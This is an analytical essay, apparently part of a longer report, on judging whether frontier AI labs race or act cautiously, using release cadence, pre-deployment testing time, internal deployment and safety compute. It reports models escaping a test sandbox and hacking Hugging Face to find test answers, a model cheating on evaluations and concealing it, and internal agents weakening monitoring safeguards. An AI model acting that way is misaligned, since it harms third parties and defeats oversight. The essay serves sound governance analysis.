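The size of each step is the rate of progress multiplied by the time between releases. At a fixed rate, halving the interval halves the step, so society absorbs the same amount of change each year in smaller pieces. But if the rate doubles while the interval halves, each step stays the same size and there are twice as many. The reply therefore depends on competition for launches not speeding up the underlying work. That is doubtful, because a rival's success can lead a company to move staff and computing power onto its main product,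 as Gemini 3's success did at OpenAI.

People also need time to adapt between releases. Anthropic and OpenAI together released a flagship model every 19 days on average in 2026, and The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) argued that customers were already falling behind. Their difficulty choosing software is only slight evidence about society as a whole, but customers are among the people with the most reason to keep up.

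A lab that spaced its releases for the public's benefit would also try not to launch at the same time as a rival, since the public would then get two steps at once. The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) counted new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta within 72 hours in early September. The small-steps argument can explain why a lab releases often, but not why it releases in the same week as its rivals.

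For some dangers, who gets a model first matters more than how large an advance it is. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a lab choosing how to release an AI that can find security flaws, which both an attacker and a defender want. The defender's welfare depends on the gap in capability between the two, however capable both become. Equal access favours the attacker, because building and testing a repair takes longer than making a flaw usable. Suppose finding a flaw takes each of them ten days, exploiting it takes two and repairing it takes twenty. If a new model cuts the search to one day, the attacker's total falls from 12 days to 3 and the defender's from 30 to 21. The attacker becomes four times as fast, but the defender only 1.4 times. A series of small releases to everybody repeats this disadvantage each time, while giving defenders early access offsets it.

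By that standard, a cautious schedule would give defenders a head start long enough to use. OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with access for all paying ChatGPT users to follow "over the coming days", as quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version with added safeguards, less than three months after the restricted Mythos. Qi predicts that limited releases will get shorter as the reward for being first grows. Two cases can't establish a trend, and OpenAI may have had its safeguards ready sooner, but a head start of a few days is still too short for a repair that takes twenty.

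## How long and how thoroughly is a model tested before release?

Racing to launch models does harm mainly by cutting the time for pre-deployment testing, in which a lab checks a model for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards. Racing and cautious labs both run these tests and publish system cards, so the fact that a lab tests its models is almost no evidence of which kind it is. The length and quality of the tests could be better evidence, but labs publish little about either.

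### From checkpoint to release

Testing begins before the lab has finished the model. Testers usually start on an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and switch to a later one when it arrives. The lab's own staff do much of the work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's comparison of nine AI companies, describes the bigger test programmes. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 troubleshoot laboratory procedures, comparing its answers with those of PhD scientists, and attack 15 simulated computer networks. Anthropic asked nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to find out how much Claude Opus 4.7 could help with known weapons.

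A test can miss a dangerous ability if the testers don't get the model to perform as well as it can. This is called elicitation, and it involves trying different prompts, giving the model tools, writing software (a scaffold) that lets it work through a long task, and allowing it enough computation. A model that fails with a poor scaffold may succeed with a better one a week later, so a hurried test tends to understate what a model can do.

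Outside evaluators add their own tests. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long software and research tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model deceives the people overseeing it. SecureBio tests models on biology, and Irregular tests them on hacking. The British and American governments also test models, through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

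Some testers instead attack the safeguards, the refusals and filters meant to stop misuse. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototype safeguards and the design of its monitoring system. Gray Swan and FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards on many harmful requests at once. OpenAI also offered $25,000 to the first outsider to find such a prompt for biology. That contest opened on April 23, 2026, the day the model was released, so its results could help improve the safeguards but came too late to affect the decision to launch.

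After testing, someone must decide whether the results allow a release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews them. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that the group had found its new models o3 and o4-mini to be below the company's "High" danger threshold in all three risk categories it tracks. The company's leaders can override the group, and the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power.

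Pressure builds as release approaches, because engineers keep changing the model while the launch date stays fixed. In November 2025, METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the second was final. The next day, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14.

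METR describes this as a two-week evaluation, but it collected nearly all the results in its report after the bug notice, which came two days before the draft. The log contains no sign that OpenAI meant to cut the test short. Bugs happen at every lab, but a lab with a flexible release date can add a week when one turns up instead of leaving testers with less time.

### Months for GPT-4, days for o3

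In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time for its newer models from months to days. Its sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). They attributed the cut to competition from other developers. GPT-4 was tested for about six months before its release in 2023, and testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the shorter testing reckless and said it was a time for more caution.

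The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports two more specific complaints. OpenAI had committed to misuse tests in which testers train a copy of the model further on specialised material (fine-tuning) to see what a determined attacker could get out of it, but it had reportedly run these tests only on older, less capable models. It had also tested checkpoints and then kept developing the models, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

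OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also said it followed best practice on fine-tuning, for which no common standard exists, and documented what it did.

Automation partly justifies shorter testing, because a lab can automate a test once it knows what to look for, and by 2025 OpenAI knew much more about that than it had in 2022. Automation is less useful for finding unexpected abilities. If testers needed two months to find some of GPT-4's abilities, that was presumably because they didn't know those abilities existed. A few days of automated tests could check o3 for everything people had learned to worry about in GPT-4 and still miss something new.

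However, the comparison with GPT-4 makes OpenAI's past testing look more cautious than it was. OpenAI started testing GPT-4 before ChatGPT had made chatbots a big business, and it had never tested anything comparable. o3 followed o1, a model of the same kind that several outside groups had already examined. A careful lab could reasonably spend less time testing a successor than testing the first model of its kind.

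METR's own records fit the sources' account fairly well. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. It tested o3 in "a relatively short time" with simple scaffolds, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores.

Suppose a racing lab would cut its testing this far with probability 0.8, and a cautious lab, with better tools and a more familiar model, would do so with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.4, and an observer who started at even odds should now think the lab is cautious with probability 27%. The dispute is mostly about the 0.3, which someone who trusts OpenAI's automation more would raise, making the evidence weaker.

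### What testers and labs reported in 2026

Fifteen months later, the complaints were similar but no longer only about OpenAI. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a model instead of weeks. Often they shared a single connection with other testers, and it had a usage cap that they reached before finishing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies granting access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

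The Axios report is decent evidence that outside testing is under strain across the industry. It is almost no evidence about whether any particular lab is racing, because Axios didn't say how much time each lab gave each tester. Testers also have an interest in getting more access, but they seem unlikely to invent a shortage that makes their own results look worse.

The survey behind the *AI Safety Index* is the best source on individual labs. Five companies replied, including the Chinese developer Z.ai, which said it had commissioned no independent outside testing before release. The other four companies' responses follow, with gaps where a company did not answer.

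| | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest continuous outside access | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 | No answer | No answer |
| Deepest access | Model without safety training or filters | Filters off | No answer | Model without safety training or filters |
| Limits on use | Above the public's, but capped | Above the public's, but capped | No answer | Above the public's, but capped |
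| Publication by testers | Pre-release results need OpenAI's approval | Google publishes its own summary | Allowed after company review | No answer |
| Released the version it last tested? | Yes, but see below | No, "very minor" changes | Yes | Yes |

The survey asked for the longest access that any evaluator received, so OpenAI's and Google's answers are consistent with testers telling Axios they had only days. One group may have had nearly three weeks while the rest had three days. The average or shortest period would have been more useful. Anthropic didn't give a length, which is hard to interpret. It leads the index overall and may have skipped the question for a mundane reason, but it deserves less benefit of the doubt because it could easily publish the number.

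Google gave testers shallower access than OpenAI and Meta did, and this affects what the tests can measure. Google switched off the filters that screen requests and answers, but the model was still trained to refuse, so a biology tester may end up measuring its willingness to answer instead of its knowledge. OpenAI and Meta provided a "helpful-only" model, which lacks that training and answers anything. Anthropic left this survey question blank, but its system card reports that UK AISI could read Opus 4.7's full reasoning when testing for misalignment.

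OpenAI's answer in the last row of the table is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet records that OpenAI released the version it tested, but the survey appendix prints Google's answer, including its references to Gemini, in OpenAI's column. Google said that it made small changes after its final round of safety tests and didn't mention them in the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card. A "yes" in this row also covers only the company's own final tests. UK AISI tested pre-release checkpoints of Opus 4.7, which may have differed from the model that customers got. After testing OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that an updated version might give different findings.

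All these answers are the companies' own, and the Institute says that it can't verify them. Evaluators' published records allow a partial check:

| Model | Outside tester | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | One week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | "A relatively short time" |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | UK AISI | No length stated |
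| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Longest of several | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Longest of several | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | No length stated |

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compiles periods like these and finds that GPT-5, released in August 2025, apparently had the longest documented window of any recent model. It also quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. The longest access that OpenAI and Google reported for their 2026 models was three weeks, or 15 business days, which is at least a week too short by that standard.

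In these figures, outside access has if anything grown since early 2025, from one week to two or three, at least for the tester with the best access. If the Financial Times was right, the large drop came between GPT-4 and the models of 2025.

### What a count of days leaves out

Two labs can each give an evaluator 14 days but allow different amounts of testing if one provides a fast private connection and the other a slow shared one. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a task, and checked 385 attempts for cheating. If every one of those attempts used its full allowance, the total would be 12.3 billion tokens. At a hypothetical cap of one million tokens a minute, this would take about nine days, or 26 if three evaluators shared the connection equally. Most attempts use much less than the maximum,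 so the real times would be shorter, but sharing would still triple them.

Automation, however, speeds up testing, because machines can run hundreds of attempts overnight and a model can do some of the checking. METR had GPT-5 search those 385 attempts for cheating, meaning cases where the model exploited a flaw in the test instead of solving the task. GPT-5 flagged 27, and people who read them decided that 14 were real. A lab with good tools can therefore do in three days what once took three weeks, which is OpenAI's main defence.

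However, the human part seems to be growing. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes if cheating counted as failure and about 3 hours 50 minutes if it counted as success. No one's conclusion depended on which estimate was right. Seven months later, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours.

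METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. More attempts of the same kind wouldn't have made the figures robust, because the problems were with the tasks and how to count the answers. Designing better tasks takes skilled people and money. One evaluator told Axios that a harder hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

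Outside testers sometimes limit how much testing a model gets. According to miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken a long time to develop. METR decided not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. Counting the absence of direct METR testing of GPT-5.5 against OpenAI would therefore be a mistake.

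That longer assessment didn't wait for a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risk from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16. A lab that lets outsiders examine its models throughout the year could need only a few days before each launch to check for surprises. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that outside testing should move into the training period, because a capable and misaligned model could already do harm during training or in the lab's own tests. Axios reported an example from the week before its report, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. Even long testing comes too late for this kind of danger if it starts only after a lab's staff are using the model widely.

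Long tests are also of little use when nobody has decided what result would stop the release. By early 2026 Claude had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability, so the company could learn nothing from spending more time on them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgement about Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The staff may well have been right, but a survey has no pass mark that an outsider can check, and the respondents work for the company that wants to release the model. METR did this review after Opus 4.6 was public.

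### Better measures of testing

Evaluator-days on the final version would be a better measure than calendar days. This measure multiplies the number of people testing by the working days they had with the model the lab released. Suppose four METR staff had worked full-time on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They had nine working days from the first checkpoint to the draft report, or 36 evaluator-days, but at most three from the bug notice to the draft, or 12 evaluator-days. The second figure is a better guide to how well METR could know the released model, although practice on the early checkpoint surely helped. Evaluators could publish such figures without revealing secrets. METR published something similar in 2025, when it wrote that it had spent roughly one working day on elicitation for each of a group of Chinese models.

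A lab could also pad this number by inviting many testers to work on easy questions, so it would help to record what the testers could see. METR got both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and it could read the model's raw reasoning. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR called its GPT-5 evaluation a big step forward, and credited its access to the model's reasoning and a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, for instance that training had not taught the model to hide what it was thinking. Those assurances are useful only if true, and METR says in its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it didn't verify them independently.

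Another indicator is which tests disappear from one release to the next. The slowest tests are human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the AI's help. Automation can't make the volunteers work faster. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic ran such trials for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. The institute also found no mention of one from OpenAI since GPT-5's system card, and none in the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is sensible to skip the trial for a modest upgrade, but a lab that skipped it for a whole series of them would end up with a much stronger model and an old trial. Outsiders can check for this by comparing successive system cards.

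Outsiders also need to know whether a tester could have published bad news. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) quotes OpenAI's contracts, which require written approval before an evaluator publishes anything drawn from an unreleased model. OpenAI says this protects confidential information and factual accuracy. METR says it had an informal understanding that approval was for those purposes, and that it changed none of its conclusions on Sol. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't regard the evaluation as formal oversight.

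The power to block publication matters even if OpenAI never uses it, because when an evaluator says nothing, readers can't tell whether the result was clean or suppressed. However, METR did publish Sol's record of cheating and concealing misbehaviour. Financial ties are a related concern. OpenAI said in its survey response that only METR and the two government institutes had no financial ties to it, though it says it never makes payment depend on results. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and tokens from developers.

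The strongest evidence of all would be a list of occasions on which a test changed what the lab did. Suppose a serious test programme has a 10% chance, at each release, of finding something that forces a delay or a change. The chance that it finds nothing in 20 releases is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

If a real testing programme has a 10% chance of finding a dangerous fault in each release, it has about a 12% chance of finding none in 20 releases. A programme that exists for show would never find any, so a record of 20 releases with no faults found is about eight times as likely under that programme. The 10% is a guess, and at 3% the ratio falls below 2. The calculation also works only if labs report the changes they make, and they have some reason not to, since customers would learn from each report that the product had a dangerous fault.

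OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, shows how a lab could report its testing. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned copies of the model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. The Financial Times' sources had said that this kind of test was missing for newer models. Outside experts reviewed the method over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the fine-tuning process in response. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Its account doesn't mention any change to the release as a result of the review.

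## Does a lab restrain its own use of a model before the public gets it?

Testers usually measure testing time up to public release, but a lab's own staff may start using the model weeks earlier, which is called internal deployment. Staff use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. A lab can therefore look cautious by keeping a model from customers for months while using it to move faster.

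A late public release is weaker evidence of caution if the lab's own staff had the model all along. Suppose a model makes a lab's researchers 30% faster, and the lab withholds it from customers for four months. The researchers still do 5.2 months' worth of work in that time, as they would have if the lab had released the model immediately. The delay reduces the lab's revenue but doesn't slow its research. The lab may also gain on its rivals, who would otherwise have bought access to the model and sped up their own work. A racing lab with enough money might withhold a model for that reason.

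A cautious lab would limit a new model to a few closely watched teams until it had checked the model, and would delay wider use if the checks went badly. A racing lab would give the model to all its staff as soon as it worked.

### How much research the models already do

The more useful a model is, the more a lab gives up by restricting its own use of it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its coding agents, which write and run software on their own, finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 25% for writing the code that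 serves models to users to 79% for watching training runs for problems.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones, raising the routine share from 26% to 72% would double the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely among tasks in the same length range, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise.

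Nor does 46% mean that research goes twice as fast. Even if agents did 46% of all research work instantly, people would still need as long as before for the other 54%, so the whole would go at most

1 / 0.54 ≈ 1.85

times as fast. The true gain is probably well below that, since experiments also have to wait for compute. An earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. It also reported that by mid-August agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than the humans worked. This compares hours, though, and an hour of an agent's time may produce much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

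In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep using coding agents. Those figures reflect the value of having any coding agents, including ones customers can buy. An unreleased model benefits a lab only by as much as it improves on the best public one, which could be a small or very large amount.

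Both racing and cautious labs may use their own models heavily. OpenAI says it wants automated research partly because an automated researcher could work on alignment, which a cautious lab would also want. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noted that the September figures came out the same weekend OpenAI's chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

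Anthropic seems not to have published a completion rate like OpenAI's. The nearest figure, cited by 新智元, is that the share of AI research and development work Claude could lead by itself reached 26% in August. Leading a piece of work is different from finishing a task unaided, so the two numbers can't show which lab relies on its models more. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* gives no number, but says that Anthropic had come to use this model "quite broadly, often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier ones. (Affordances are the tools and permissions a model gets.) Anthropic did this because it had found the model unusually reliable, but it meant that a more capable model was working with less supervision.

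### Harm that happens before release

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thinks the focus on release is out of date. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted.

Whether withholding a model protects the public depends on the kind of harm. Criminals can't misuse a model they can't reach, so withholding it protects the public from misuse, at least until somebody steals it. But a model that does damage on its own needs only access to computers, which the lab gives it long before any customer does.

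The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best evidence for Hobbhahn's view. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had made them less likely to refuse such work and had left its deployment safeguards off to measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026). The models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had instructed them to target the company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

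Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the prototype was the main driver. OpenAI never planned to release it, so a rule requiring safety tests before release would not have applied to it.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. After an internal alert on July 19, OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on July 20 and publicly took responsibility a day later. It had missed earlier chances, including one on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents and the staff on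 call decided that the test didn't need to stop.

Cautious labs also have to run dangerous tests, and these can go wrong. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, so the breach does little to distinguish OpenAI from its rivals. The June 27 decision is more informative, because stopping would have delayed OpenAI somewhat. But on-call staff at any lab can misjudge an alert, and Axios doesn't connect the decision to a launch date.

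All of this happened in a test, but ordinary internal use has also caused trouble. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said in an incident report of October 20 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. This is closer to the separate danger of internal deployment, which is that a model that helps build and monitor its successors could make them less safe without ever reaching a customer.

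OpenAI's response to the breach also shows how a lab can restrain one model without slowing down much. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for deployment. Then on August 7, early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments. Over the next week, OpenAI reported, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in these training workloads fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%.

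A cautious lab has no reason to leave chips idle if its other models are safe to train, so this isn't damning. OpenAI also published the numbers itself, which is more useful than only announcing that it had restricted Astra. They suggest that the August restrictions were a real precaution against one model's abilities but slowed OpenAI's overall pace only slightly.

### Checks before staff get a model

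For its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside safety tests were completed before or after broad internal deployment, in which many teams have access to a model for normal use. OpenAI said the tests were completed after, and one other company said before. The institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins.

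If a racing lab would give OpenAI's answer with probability 0.8 and a cautious lab with probability 0.4, the likelihood ratio for caution is one half, and an observer who started at even odds should lower the probability that OpenAI is cautious to one third. I would not lower it further, because the question covered only outside tests and OpenAI may have finished some of its own first. OpenAI also deserves some credit for giving an unflattering answer.

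The institute then asked how much safety testing each company requires before broad internal use. OpenAI chose none of the listed levels. It wrote that deploying a model with strong hacking abilities internally could be risky in itself, because the model might copy itself out of the company's control or sabotage research. It also said it was speeding up its work on evaluations and safeguards. It described only one safeguard in detail, a monitoring system in which a powerful reasoning model reads the full record of what internal coding agents do, including their private reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. This monitoring is useful, but an alert comes after the agent has started to misbehave, and staff may decide to carry on, as they did on June 27.

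Another respondent, apparently Z.ai, reported formal requirements for internal use that were less strict than those for public release. It said it logs all internal use, keeps the logs for at least 30 days and checks every interaction for abnormal activity. It also said it monitors outputs live and automatically edits or replaces suspicious ones.

OpenAI has moved towards earlier checks since the breach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it treats the most rigorous form as an aspiration. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, lists internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. Almost any company would promise something similar after such an incident,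 so a change in OpenAI's answer to the institute's first question would be better evidence of caution.

Anthropic required a check before internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it gave only to selected outsiders in April 2026, and devoted a section of the system card to the procedure. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment chapter, staff from alignment, interpretability and security had 24 hours to examine the model before colleagues could use it in agentic tools. They ran about 12 lines of assessment in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals.

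The review missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only when staff were using the model under monitoring. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that the situations Anthropic worried about, long tasks on networked systems, were hard to test in advance. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model, so anyone who judged it by the version outsiders received would have missed most of the problems.

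A racing lab could easily accept a one-day delay for the sake of its reputation, so the review is weak evidence of caution, though it did give somebody a chance to say no. Its failure also complicates the advice to test first. If only real use brings out the worst behaviour, a lab that keeps the model from all its staff until testing is complete will learn less about it. The institute distinguishes broad deployment from "development access", which only the teams testing or developing a model have. A lab could address this problem by letting a few such teams work with the model for several weeks, under close monitoring, and opening it to everyone else only after reviewing what happened.

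### What outsiders could measure

Dates would settle much of this. The assessment lag is the number of days from the first broad internal use of a model to its first completed safety assessment, and it is negative if the assessment came first. The disclosure lag is the number of days from first internal use to the day the lab tells the public about the model. Outsiders can also check whether a lab's regular risk reports cover models it hasn't released. Little of this is public today:

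| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment lag | Negative for Mythos Preview, after a 24-hour internal review | Positive for outside tests of GPT-5.5, length not published |
| Disclosure lag | 42 days for Mythos Preview | Not published |
| Reports on unreleased models | Yes, if Anthropic judges that they add significant risk | Reported on its research prototype after the breach |

Google DeepMind has added internal deployment to its safety framework, according to the institute, but no lab seems to publish either lag routinely.

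A lab could make its assessment lag negative by calling an hour's work an assessment, so the number means little without a description of the tests. The disclosure lag doesn't show how a lab used the model before disclosing it. Anthropic opened the first early version of Mythos Preview to staff on February 24, 2026 and published the system card 42 days later, on April 7. The lag would be the same whether a lab spent that time looking for faults or building its next model, so an outsider would also need to know what staff were using the model for. A lab can publish this information, as OpenAI did when it reported that most of the Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments between July 20 and August 6, measured by computing power, were meant to test its new safety and security measures.

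Risk reports are the most developed of the three. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy released on February 24 requires the company to publish one every three to six months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the coverage of internal models a meaningful step forward, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the lab has it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the Mythos system card, is one such report on a model the public couldn't use.

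But Anthropic decides which internal models pose enough additional risk to include in the reports, and Williams and Freund point out that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself. The reports also come out less often than the models. Anthropic was releasing a model every 26 days in the second half of 2026, so about seven could come out within a six-month reporting period, and its staff could have used each one for weeks before its release.

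## What share of a lab's compute goes to safety work?

What staff can do with a model depends on how many chips they have to run it on, so how a lab divides compute among its teams is a good guide to its priorities, including for models it hasn't released. Every team wants more compute than it gets, and compute used for safety research can't be used to train the next model or serve customers. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that when Anthropic runs short of compute, it has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer capacity elsewhere, possibly at a higher price.

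The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has compute equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 1% of that compute costs about $300 million a year. A racing lab would be reluctant to spend several times that on research that didn't improve its products, so a high share would be good evidence of caution if outsiders could see it, but they almost never can. The best-documented case is a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

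### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported ten months after the promise that the Superalignment team had never received close to that share. According to his half-dozen sources, OpenAI gives each team a compute budget that it reassesses every quarter, and teams can request extra, or "flex", compute between reviews. Superalignment's regular budget was far below 20%, and leaders routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made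 the decisions. The team still published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

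In 2026, a New Yorker investigation reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. If that figure counts chips, the team's share of computing power was even smaller. For example, if an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, 2% of the chips supply about 0.7% of the computing power. The investigation may share some sources with the earlier report, so it adds more precision than confirmation.

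Factors other than racing could explain the shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, who returned within days. The team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. A sixth source said the shortage had existed from the start. Chips were also scarce for everyone, and Kahn doesn't report how often OpenAI refused other teams. If it refused most requests from every team, its refusals of Superalignment's requests are weak evidence of racing.

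The team's 25 people might well have struggled to use a fifth of OpenAI's compute at once. Epoch AI found that the company's fleet, measured by electrical power, tripled each year. Dividing 1.7 million by three twice gives about 190,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023, and probably fewer, because older chips did less work per watt. A fifth of that is 38,000, or roughly 1,500 for each member of the team. But the team asked for more compute than it had and OpenAI refused, which is more telling than how far the team's share fell short of 20%.

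If there is a 70% chance that a racing lab would treat its main alignment team this way, and a 25% chance that a cautious lab short of chips would, the likelihood ratio of cautious to racing is about 0.36. An observer who started at even odds should then put the probability that the lab is cautious at 26%. This evidence is about OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, and Sutskever, Leike and Murati have all left since.

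### Twenty percent of what?

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

The wording also tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had already secured by July 2023. Call that amount *C*. If OpenAI spreads 20% of *C* evenly over four years, safety gets 0.05*C* a year. Meanwhile the fleet grows. If it triples annually, as Epoch's figures suggest, capacity goes *C*, 3*C*, 9*C*, 27*C*, and the share in year *t* is

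0.05 / 3^(t − 1)

which falls from 5% in the first year to about 0.2% in the fourth. OpenAI would have kept its promise exactly. The possible readings compare like this:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8C |
| 20% of C every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.8C |
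| 5% of C every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2C |
| 1% of C for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2C |

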